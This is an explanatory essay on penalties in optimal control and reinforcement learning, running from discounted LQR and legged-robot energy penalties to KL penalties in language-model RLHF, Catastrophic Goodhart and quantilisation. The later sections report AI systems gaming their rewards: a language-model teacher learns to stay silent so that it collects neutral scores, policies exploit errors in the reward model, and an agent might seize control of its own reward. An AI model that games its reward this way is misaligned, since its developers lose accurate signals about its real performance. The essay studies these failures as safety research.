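So far the agent has cared as much about a cost in a century as about one today. Many agents instead discount the future, multiplying a cost t years away by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, prove that this has the same effect on the solution as making the system more stable. In the gain formula, a − ρ/2 takes the place of a:

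k = (a − ρ/2 + √((a − ρ/2)² + b²q/λ)) / b.

This is because each cost is proportional to the square of the gap or the action. Multiplying both the gap and the action by e^(−ρt/2) therefore multiplies every cost by e^(−ρt), and the rescaled gap grows at the rate a − ρ/2.

If a debt grows at 2% a year (a = 0.02) and the discount rate is 10% (ρ = 0.1), again with b = q = 1, the agent behaves as if the debt were shrinking at 3% a year.

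| λ | Gain without discounting | Gain with ρ = 0.1 | The debt under the discounting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.074 | shrinks 5.4% a year |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.002 | grows 1.8% a year |
| 1,000,000 | 0.040 | 0.00002 | grows 2.0% a year |

Once the penalty weight exceeds 625, the agent lets the debt grow forever, even though it foresees this growth exactly, because the squared debt grows at 4% a year and the agent discounts it at 10%.

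The outcome at very high penalty weights depends on how the growth rate a compares with the discount rate ρ. If a is below ρ/2, the agent becomes idle. If a is above ρ, it still brings the problem under control. Between these values, it keeps acting but never brings the problem under control. At 8% interest and the same discount rate as before, the gain approaches 0.06, so the agent pays off 6% of the debt each year while the debt still grows by 2%. Such an agent responds gently to a gap of any given size, but it never stops acting, and its payments grow without limit along with the debt.

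Bijl and Schön (2017), in *Optimal controller/observer gains of discounted-cost LQG systems*, give the general guarantee that, in effect, any remaining growth will be slower than ρ/2. Engineers also use the formula in reverse, weighting later costs more heavily than earlier ones. This raises the gain and forces the system to settle at a chosen rate.

The same thing happens when time comes in steps and each step's penalties count γ times as much as those of the step before. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) gives the example of a state that doubles at every step if left alone, with equal weights on state and action. The state still grows under the best controller if γ is below 1/3.

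Discounting can also make a penalised agent do harm by acting, not just by doing too little. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two variables that would settle if left alone. For values of γ between 0.02 and 0.12, which is extremely heavy discounting, the best controller makes the system unstable, even though it pays a penalty for every action. It reduces costs in the next step or two but sets off later growth, which has little weight in the discounted total. Below 0.02, the controller does so little that the system is stable again.

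Adjusting the cost weights doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) considers systems with two variables. Without control, one vanishes and the other doubles at each step. For any positive weights and any discount heavy enough to give inaction a finite cost, there is some way of connecting the input to the variables for which the lowest-cost controller leaves the system unstable, even though a stabilising controller exists.

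### Noise

Real systems are also subject to random shocks. If the shocks simply add to the motion, the best gain is exactly the same as without them, so the agent acts no more or less forcefully. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. The shocks add their variance to the expected squared gap, and the agent can't change that addition by acting differently now, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Uncertainty about the effect of the agent's own actions does affect the choice, because it grows with the size of the action.

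Noise does raise the cost. In Bijl and Schön's summary of the undiscounted case, the cost per unit of time settles at S times the noise intensity. For b = q = 1 and a weight of 100, S is 0.5 in the stable system and 200.5 in the unstable one. Noise also keeps the agent acting indefinitely. With unit noise, its average squared action is 2 in the unstable system and close to zero in the stable one. The regulator resists every departure from the target in the same way, whether or not the agent caused it.

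If the agent can't observe the state directly, it can apply the same gain to its best estimate of the state. Bijl and Schön prove that this remains true with discounting, although discounting changes the best way to form the estimate.

### What carries over to other systems

These results assume linear dynamics, a known model and exact optimisation. The known model is the easiest assumption to relax. *Linear Quadratic Regulator* derives a safety margin for undiscounted controllers that observe the whole state. The system remains stable as long as actions have more than half their expected effect, with no upper limit. The factor of a half appears as the action penalty grows very large, because the gain then approaches 2a, twice the minimum needed for stability. This margin applies to continuous time. In a system that moves in discrete steps, a large enough push overshoots the target by more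 than the original gap.

An agent can also learn the controller without a model. Perdomo and colleagues start by discounting future costs so heavily that doing nothing has a finite total cost. They improve the controller through small adjustments in a simulator, reduce the discounting slightly, and repeat until no discounting remains. They prove that, for linear systems, this method ends close to the optimal regulator after a manageable number of simulations. A controller learned this way should therefore have the same minimum gain against unstable modes.

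For smooth nonlinear systems, their method finds a nearly optimal controller for the linear approximation around the target and provably stabilises the real system in some neighbourhood of it, so the regulator's results hold locally. Farther away, You and colleagues confirm that the best action is still the stake divided by 2λ when the dynamics are linear in the action. But the stake is no longer proportional to the gap, so there is no single gain, and aggressiveness can vary between states.

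The claim that no penalty weight makes the agent give up is particularly fragile because it assumes that losses grow without bound. A broom that falls from a palm lands on the floor and stays there, so if the agent discounts future losses at all, the total loss from letting it fall is finite. Under a heavy enough penalty, the agent will correct a slight lean but let the broom fall if it leans further. The bounded goals that Armstrong and Levinstein recommended have a similar effect, because the agent gives up once the penalties for stabilising the system would exceed what it could lose by failing.

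Exact optimisation is the hardest assumption to replace. The Riccati equation for one variable has two roots, and the solution above uses the positive one. For a = −1 and b = q = λ = 1, the other root gives a gain of −2.414, so the controller pushes the system away from its target, even though the system would have settled there by itself. You et al. prove that with n variables there are at least as many solutions as ways of choosing n items from 2n (184,756 for ten variables), and that only one of them produces a stable system. They show that learning methods that solve this kind of equation can settle on an unstable solution. Their remedy is a neural network that can only represent positive future costs, which rules out the wrong root.

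## What learned controllers do when action is costly

A linear-quadratic regulator is designed from known equations of motion, so its designer can calculate the benefit of a push before the controller makes one. A controller that learns by reinforcement usually has no such equations. It tries actions, largely at random at first, and shifts toward the ones that led to more reward, so it can weigh a penalty only against rewards it has already received. The penalty applies from the first action, but the reward may come only after hundreds of well-chosen actions in a row. An agent may therefore stop moving before it discovers that moving can lead to reward.

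### The standing-still trap

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps, an action of size a costs λa², and completing the task earns 500 points. The agent starts by drawing its actions from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If p is the chance that these random actions complete the task, the agent's expected return is

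500p − 1,000λσ².

With λ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 125 points. A skilled agent using the same amount of force would still earn 375 points after the penalty, and a planner with a good model would find such a plan. But if random actions succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the expected reward is only half a point, and the agent can gain far more by shrinking its actions. Smaller actions also make success less likely, because after N random steps of typical size σ, an agent is only about σ√N from where it started. Steps a tenth as large take it a tenth as far. The agent therefore drifts toward doing nothing and scores zero.

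A penalised agent may stand still because the penalty outweighs anything it could earn, or because it never found the reward. A designer can't tell which by watching it.

An agent can learn to avoid penalties by staying still even when its reward doesn't come all at once. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to move at whatever velocity an operator commands in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They subtracted penalties from the reward for lost power, jerky motion, slipping feet and several other things. They observed that the robot could learn to ignore the command and stand still, because this keeps several of the penalties low.

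The shape of their reward helps to explain this. The reward is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the difference between the commanded velocity and the actual one. At a command of 1.5 metres a second, a motionless robot earns about 10% of the full reward. Shuffling forward at 0.1 metres a second raises that only to 14% and immediately adds to the penalties. The large gains come at speeds closer to the command, which a robot can't reach early in training.

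### Extreme actions, with and without a penalty

Seyde and colleagues (2021) compared the theory of bang-bang control with what learned controllers do. They trained controllers on eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, using four algorithms with very different methods (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2). The tasks included swinging a pole upright on a cart and making a four-legged body run. Each algorithm normally draws its actions from a Gaussian, which allows any force within the limits. For comparison, the researchers built versions that could choose only full force in one direction or the other.

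The controllers restricted to full force generally did as well as the normal ones. The normal controllers had mostly learned the same behaviour, and on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks they consistently chose forces near the limits. To test whether full force helps only with exploration, the researchers trained a full-force student to copy a fully trained Gaussian controller. It did about as well as an unrestricted student on every task they tried except the Humanoid. Delayed or noisy sensor readings hurt restricted and normal controllers about equally. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's own dynamics smooth out the jumps in force.

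Only two of the eight tasks included an action penalty in the standard reward. On one of them, Cartpole Swingup, the Gaussian controller used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it balanced. This fits the theory that a penalty has less effect when more is at stake.

The next experiments tested exploration on Cartpole, Walker and Quadruped tasks in three versions: with frequent reward, with sparse reward, and with sparse reward plus a quadratic action penalty. At each step, the penalty subtracted half the average squared action from a reward of at most one point. With frequent reward, all the controllers performed similarly. With sparse reward and the penalty, the Gaussian controllers and those that could choose between full force and no force fell to zero return, while the bang-bang controllers still solved the tasks.

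The penalty stopped the controllers that could use less force, but the one type that always uses full force still succeeded. It loses half a point per step whatever it does, and a constant deduction doesn't favour one action over another, so the penalty didn't change its behaviour. It kept losing that half point after it had solved the task, when a gentler controller could have eased off.

Where reward is easy to find, the penalty does moderate behaviour. Seyde and colleagues trained Gaussian controllers on the Walker and Quadruped tasks with a quadratic penalty on the action, a penalty on the change from one action to the next, or both. The actions became smaller and smoother, but the controllers withstood disturbances only slightly better, and the Quadruped scored lower on the original reward.

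### How an energy penalty produced better gaits

A penalty can also improve behaviour. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to move forward at a target speed. At every time step they subtracted 0.04 times the mechanical power of its motors from its reward. They didn't program any gait. The robot learned to walk at a low target speed, trot at a medium speed, moving diagonal legs together, and bounce at a high speed, with all its feet off the ground for about half of each cycle.

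Without the energy penalty, the simulated robots tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency. These gaits satisfied the reward for speed, but Fu and colleagues judged that they could burn out the motors and wouldn't transfer to a real robot. Many different leg movements produce the same forward speed, so they earn the same speed reward. The energy penalty favors the movements that use less energy, so it can reduce wasted effort without making the robot slower.

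The table compares the learned gaits, in simulation, with those of a conventional controller that follows a programmed gait and doesn't minimise energy directly.

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The learned walk uses 65% less energy than the programmed one, but at high speed the saving is only 3%. The penalty weight was the same at all three speeds, yet the robot used about twelve times as much power when bouncing as when walking. The penalty led the robot to meet each target speed using the least energy, but the target determined how forcefully it had to move.

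Fu and colleagues' robot also learned to stand still early in training, which used very little energy, and only later began to move. Its reward probably explains why it didn't keep standing still. It lost 20 points for every metre per second by which it missed the target speed, so the first small increase in speed earned as much as any later one. If the energy figures are in joules, walking earned the robot about 7 points more per step than standing, and the energy penalty subtracted less than half a point.

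The penalty alone didn't produce good gaits. When Fu and colleagues kept it but trained the robot on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in unstable gaits. They also trained one controller to handle every speed from the start, but it learned only to walk and trot, even at speeds where trotting wastes energy. They had to train separate controllers first and then have a combined one learn from them.

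### Waiting, then running

Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so an action penalty can lead an agent to delay. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target up to 5 metres away. The robot was rewarded for its position only in the last second, but penalties for torque, acceleration and abrupt changes applied throughout. It learned to wait until the last moment and then suddenly run to the target.

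Suppose an agent has to cover a fixed distance in steps of size aₜ, each with a penalty of λaₜ², and each step's penalty counts γ times as much as the one before. To minimise the sum of γᵗλaₜ², the agent must keep γᵗaₜ the same at every step, so each step is 1/γ times as large as the one before. With γ = 0.99 and 250 steps, the last step is about twelve times as large as the first. Without discounting, the quadratic penalty would spread the movement evenly.

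Rudin and colleagues gave the robot its position reward only at the end of each episode. A robot that earns more the longer it stays near the target should arrive as fast as possible, and they describe the resulting motion as close to bang-bang. With the reward at the end, the robot can move as gently as the deadline allows without losing any reward. Robots trained this way also crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres with 95% success, compared with 0.65 metres for robots that earned the position reward throughout. However, Rudin and colleagues also needed a penalty of one point whenever the robot was nearly stationary and still more than half a metre from the target, so the robot was penalised both for acting and for not acting.

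### Penalties that start low and rise

Aractingi and colleagues avoided the standing-still trap by introducing the penalties gradually. Their total reward was

r_velocity − k·r_penalties,

where k rose in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 1. The robot first learned to follow commands in any way it could, and then refined its movements as the penalties grew.

In the invented example, λ starts at zero, so the agent has no reason to shrink its actions and keeps exploring. Once it succeeds nine times in ten, it earns 450 points on average. Raising λ to 0.5 then reduces this to 325, still far better than the zero it would get by standing still. From there the agent can improve its score by cutting wasted force.

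Aractingi and colleagues compared training with and without the schedule, using three runs of each. Robots trained with the full penalties from the start learned more slowly, varied more between runs, and ended with a lower reward. They incurred low penalties but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Robots trained without any penalties followed it very well, but nothing in their training encouraged low power use or smooth motion.

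Later work uses the same idea in other forms. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) describes a controller that balances a skid-steer loader, a compact construction vehicle. The penalty for missing the commanded wheel speed stayed small while the agent learned to balance, which took until about iteration 300, and the researchers raised it between iterations 400 and 590. Although this penalty was on error rather than effort, it could have interfered with early learning in the same way. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) proposes a two-stage reward schedule and applies it to twelve Control Suite tasks, with a penalty on the absolute value of the action as the secondary term. Rudin and colleagues instead kept the penalties and added a temporary reward for moving toward the target, which they removed once the robot was earning half the maximum task reward.

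Many developers train controllers without a schedule. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained seven kinds of legged robot with fixed penalties on joint acceleration and changes of action, and usually on squared torque as well. For one four-legged robot, the weight on squared torque is 0.00001. If each of its twelve motors exerted 40 newton-metres, the penalty would be about 0.19, against a reward of up to 1 for following the commanded velocity. They also found that robots learned faster and more stably when their initial random actions were small and close to the default posture. This seems to conflict with the sparse-reward results of Seyde and colleagues, but these robots earn reward for velocity at every step, so they don't have to search far for it.

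### What the final weight still decides

Once the schedule ends, the agent faces the full penalty, and the penalty's weight determines how much performance the agent gives up. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight on power lost to motor heat and joint friction and kept the other penalties in place. They then measured each trained controller in simulation for five seconds at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres a second.

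| Weight on power | Average power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

They recommend weights of 3 to 4, which save over 30% of the power (38% and 42% by these figures) while nearly doubling the error. The first 4 watts of savings add 0.013 metres a second to the error. Going from a weight of 10 to 20 saves 2.2 watts more and adds 0.077 metres a second, about ten times as much error per watt saved. The errors vary so much around these averages that small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

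Aractingi and colleagues write that training fails at weights above 10, but the last row fits poorly with that. An average error of 0.275 metres a second means the robot was still moving at more than 1.2 metres a second, so it hadn't learned to stand still. They may have rejected the controller for some other fault, such as an unusable gait, but the figures show a gradual decline.

The power needed for a given accuracy also depended on what was penalised. With separate penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration, the robot used 15.5 watts with an error of 0.122. A power penalty with a weight of 2 gave the same accuracy at 12 watts.

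A more recent study, *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (Li, Bhimwal and colleagues, 2026), found a sudden collapse. It used a robot that balances on two wheels and has propellers to help it climb steps. The researchers first trained a controller without an energy penalty until the robot could climb. They then continued training from that controller with five different penalty weights and tested the results in simulation on 6-centimetre steps.

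The robot climbed at least one step in 52.6% of episodes at a weight of 0. This share fell to 39.8% at a weight of 4, stayed about the same at 6, and dropped to 11.8% at 8. Over the whole range, the energy used in episodes where the robot climbed exactly one step fell from 740 to 505 joules. Li and colleagues counted only those episodes because a robot that rarely climbs would otherwise appear efficient.

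This result matters for schedules because all these controllers could climb at the start. The robot at weight 8 had already found the reward, yet it mostly stopped earning it. The best policy at that weight may be to climb rarely, or the robot may have lost a skill during training that was still worth having. Li and colleagues trained only one controller per weight, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a designer who had tested weights of 4 and 6 would have had no warning of what happened at 8.

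### What schedules leave unsolved

When the action penalty rises during training, the agent at first acts with little or no restraint. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. But an agent learning in the real world would be least restrained when it was also least competent, which is the opposite of what someone worried about side effects would want.

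*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abruptly changing the reward during training can disrupt the agent's estimates of future reward, because those estimates refer to an objective that no longer applies. Such changes can also encourage the agent to exploit loopholes, or leave it with a policy suited to an intermediate objective. The book advises measuring performance against the final task throughout training. Raising the penalty too early can bring back the trap, but if it rises late, the agent must change habits it has already formed without it.

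The designer still has to find the final weight. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, point out that a controller may do very little if the penalty on jerky actions is weighted too heavily, and may ignore the penalty if the weight is too small. They leave the reward unchanged and either train the network to give similar actions in similar situations or build that property into it. Their best combination of the two methods made control 26.8% smoother than ordinary training did, and performance fell by at most 2.8% on any task. Smoothness is only part of gentleness, however, since a controller can apply a large force smoothly. Another option is to replace the weight with a firm limit on effort.

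None of this ensures that a controller will stop when its effort achieves nothing. Li and colleagues tested their energy-penalised controller on a real robot, and it cleared two steps in eight of ten trials, using 823 joules on average when it succeeded. The highest energy use in any of their hardware tests was 1,788 joules, in a run where the robot jammed against a step. At other times it leaned against a step with its wheels slipping, and it never backed away to try again. The penalty in training estimated the wheels' energy use from their commanded speed, so it omitted the extra current that a stalled wheel draws. Training episodes also ended when the robot leaned too far, so it had little experience of such positions. Li and colleagues don't identify a single cause, but they conclude that the robot needs to detect when contact is unproductive and learn how to retreat.

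## Penalising departure from a reference policy

A penalty on force discourages both useful and harmful force. A designer who already has a policy that behaves acceptably can instead penalise the agent for departing from it. This became the usual penalty in training language models, where the reference policy is typically an earlier version of the same model. The penalty is larger for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but it grows only logarithmically as actions get rarer, so a large enough reward can still make a drastic action worthwhile.

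### How the penalty works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so its policy is a distribution over possible texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only on this score may exploit the reward model's errors, and that developers therefore typically add a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy.

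Write π for the agent's policy and π₀ for the reference policy. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions x. The logarithm compares how likely the two policies are to take an action, and the sum averages this over the actions the agent takes. The result is zero if the policies are identical. If the reference policy chooses between two answers by tossing a coin and the agent always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

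Training software often estimates this penalty token by token. It subtracts from the reward λ times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the two policies, so a token that is twice as likely under the agent's policy as under the reference policy lowers the reward by 0.69λ. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer.

The quadratic action penalty turns out to be a special case. Suppose a robot draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference policy is a bell curve with mean μ₀ and the same σ. The logarithm of the ratio is

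((x − μ₀)² − (x − μ)²) / (2σ²).

Under the agent's own policy, (x − μ₀)² averages σ² + (μ − μ₀)² and (x − μ)² averages σ², so

KL(π‖π₀) = (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ²).

With μ₀ = 0, this is a quadratic penalty on the agent's average action, with weight λ/(2σ²). An ordinary quadratic penalty therefore amounts to a KL penalty whose reference policy is random jitter around zero force. If σ, the width of the jitter, is a tenth as large, the penalty on the same average action is a hundred times as large.

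### The best policy under the penalty

The agent maximises its average reward minus λ times the divergence. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

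r(x) = λ log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ log Z.

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The agent can't change λ log Z. The divergence from π\* is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well as π\*.

Each λ of reward advantage over an alternative multiplies the odds of choosing an action over that alternative by e, about 2.7. At λ = 1, an advantage of 2.3 points makes those odds ten times what they were under the reference policy. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, but a language model gives every possible text at least some probability.

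Under this formula, the robot's behaviour changes gradually as the reward grows. If each unit of action earns b, the mean action moves from μ₀ to μ₀ + bσ²/λ and the spread stays the same, so doubling b doubles the shift in the mean. The response is very different when one rare action earns far more than any other.

### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose the reference policy takes some drastic action once in a million times. The action earns 20 points, and everything else earns 0. The formula gives the drastic action a probability of

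e^(20/λ) / (e^(20/λ) + 999,999).

| λ | Probability of the drastic action | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 13.8 |
| 1.25 | 90% | 12.1 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.004 |

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 turns an agent that almost always takes the drastic action into one that rarely does. Even then, the agent takes it about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy.

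The change is abrupt because the penalty is nearly proportional to how often the agent takes the action. If it does so with probability p, the divergence is almost exactly

13.8p − H(p),

where 13.8 is the logarithm of a million and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The agent's net score is therefore

(20 − 13.8λ)p + λH(p).

The first term is linear in p, so on its own it would push p to 0 or 1, much as an absolute-value penalty produces either no action or full force. H(p) is at most 0.69 and only makes the switch between 0 and 1 more gradual. The switch happens around λ = 20/13.8, or about 1.45.

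An agent that always takes the drastic action incurs the maximum penalty for that action, 13.8λ, which is the penalty weight λ times the logarithm of the action's rarity. Making the action a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9λ. At λ = 1, an action with a reference probability of one in a billion would still have a 33% probability under the penalised policy. But the reward counts in full. As in the one-step case, only the ratio of reward to weight matters, so if the drastic action's reward were 40 points instead of 20, the agent with a weight of 2 would take it 99.8% of the time.

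### Errors in the reward

In language-model training, the worrying actions are often those that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of such errors by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and then trained language models against the smaller ones. As the language models moved away from the reference policy, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. A KL penalty worked about as well as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the large reward model's score at any given distance from the reference policy, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model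 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty can make up for such errors. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) Let V be the real benefit of an answer and X the error in its score, so that the measured reward is

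U = V + X.

Kwa and colleagues' negative result applies when the measured reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed and has a finite average. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of the reward exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, so very high rewards are rare but not extremely rare. They prove that, for any target average reward and any positive limit on divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. For language models, they also assume that the reward depends only on the finished text.

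Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but occasionally gives an answer with a very high score. Suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. The agent raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t, but keeps the relative probabilities the same among answers that score above t and among those that don't.

| t | Chance of scoring above t, reference | Chance of scoring above t, agent | Gain in average score | Divergence (nats) |
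|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

Higher scores are rarer, but the agent also needs them less often to achieve the same gain. The penalty for each use grows with the logarithm of the rarity, while the score itself grows much faster, so the total penalty for that gain becomes almost zero. With 1,000/t in place of 10/t, the gain would be about 1,500 points, and the divergence would still approach zero as t grew.

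If V is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the divergence is tiny. The measured reward can therefore rise without limit while the real benefit stays no higher than under the reference policy. Raising λ doesn't help, because the agent can always find a policy with a larger reward and smaller divergence.

The penalty works much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the real benefit. Limiting the divergence then limits how much errors can inflate the average score, and part of the agent's gain is real. Suppose the real benefit V and the error X are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 4. With a penalty weight of λ, the best policy raises the average of V by 1/λ and the average of X by 4/λ, so a fifth of the measured gain is real at any weight. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, the real benefit grows without limit as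 λ approaches zero.

It matters whether the reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true quality. In one of their examples, the reward model scores ordinary answers with a lot of noise and scores unusually good or bad answers exactly. An agent that accepts only the highest scores then ends up with ordinary answers, because such scores come from lucky errors much more often than from real excellence. The agent gains nothing even though the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of quality.

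Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to a bell curve. They also searched for short texts that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score highly. The best one was so improbable under the reference policy that producing it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. This suggests current reward models don't have heavy tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

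They suspect that over-optimisation happens anyway because the errors aren't independent of quality. Their theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may not find them. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, as Armstrong and Levinstein's bounded goals would, but it has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to distinguish between a large loss and a ruinous one.

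### A reference policy that only imitates

A language model's reference policy is itself a trained imitation of human writers. Developers may trust those writers, but they can only penalise departure from the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the writers and the imitation could remove most of the penalty's protection.

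Training an imitator ensures that actions people often take are reasonably likely under the model, but not that actions they never take are impossible. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. By the usual measure, this is a nearly perfect imitation, with a divergence of about a millionth of a nat. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. If the reward for that action is high enough, an agent can then take it often.

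The main theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict well gain weight. Any of these programs can be altered by adding an instruction to start pursuing a very high reward if some unprecedented event E happens. Until then, the altered program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of past data can count against it, and it has less weight only because it is longer.

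If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered programs keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the originals' weight. The agent can therefore switch to nearly maximal reward after E for a total penalty of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. Twenty bits would make this switch a one-in-a-million action. A more realistic instruction might need 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, but the penalty applies only once, so over a million tokens it averages less than a thousandth of a nat per token.

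More training data barely helps, because it is still unknown how the people would behave after an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues prove that new events with short descriptions keep occurring, and that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

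No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which would require unlimited computation. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful, as it would be if the agent had to take control of its own reward to get it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested whether the mechanism appears in an existing model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference policy and trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The agent earned more reward when an automatic rater judged the student's replies more positive.

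They first tried a penalty with a fixed weight and had trouble tuning it. At a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and at a weight high enough to prevent this, it never learned much. They replaced the penalty with a firm limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence per conversation.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the rater gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, presumably a safer return than real conversation. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the reference model was likely to continue the pattern, so staying silent used almost none of it. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behaviour with less success.

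When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. The 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often in longer ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

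The experiment supports the part of the argument in which a reward-seeking agent is penalised once for entering a simple pattern and then only a little for staying in it. It doesn't test whether very rewarding strategies are generally simple, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is far less serious than a catastrophe.

KL divergence still has an advantage over some other measures. Total variation distance, for example, counts only how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others, so a limit of 1% lets the agent take an action 1% of the time even if the reference policy would almost never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

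One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, so an action with zero probability under any model gets zero from the imitator too. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As long as the true model of the people is in the set, any limit on divergence from this imitator also limits divergence from the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it would need people available to answer its requests for help.

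### Quantilisation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes a different way of using a reference policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed an agent that ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and then chooses at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its reference probability. She called this agent a quantiliser. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

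A quantiliser never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Let c(x) be the harm an action does, in any units, as long as it is never negative. The expected harm under the quantiliser's policy Q then satisfies

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(x)c(x).

If actions drawn from the reference policy do 10 dollars of damage on average, a 0.1-quantiliser does at most 100 dollars of damage on average. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

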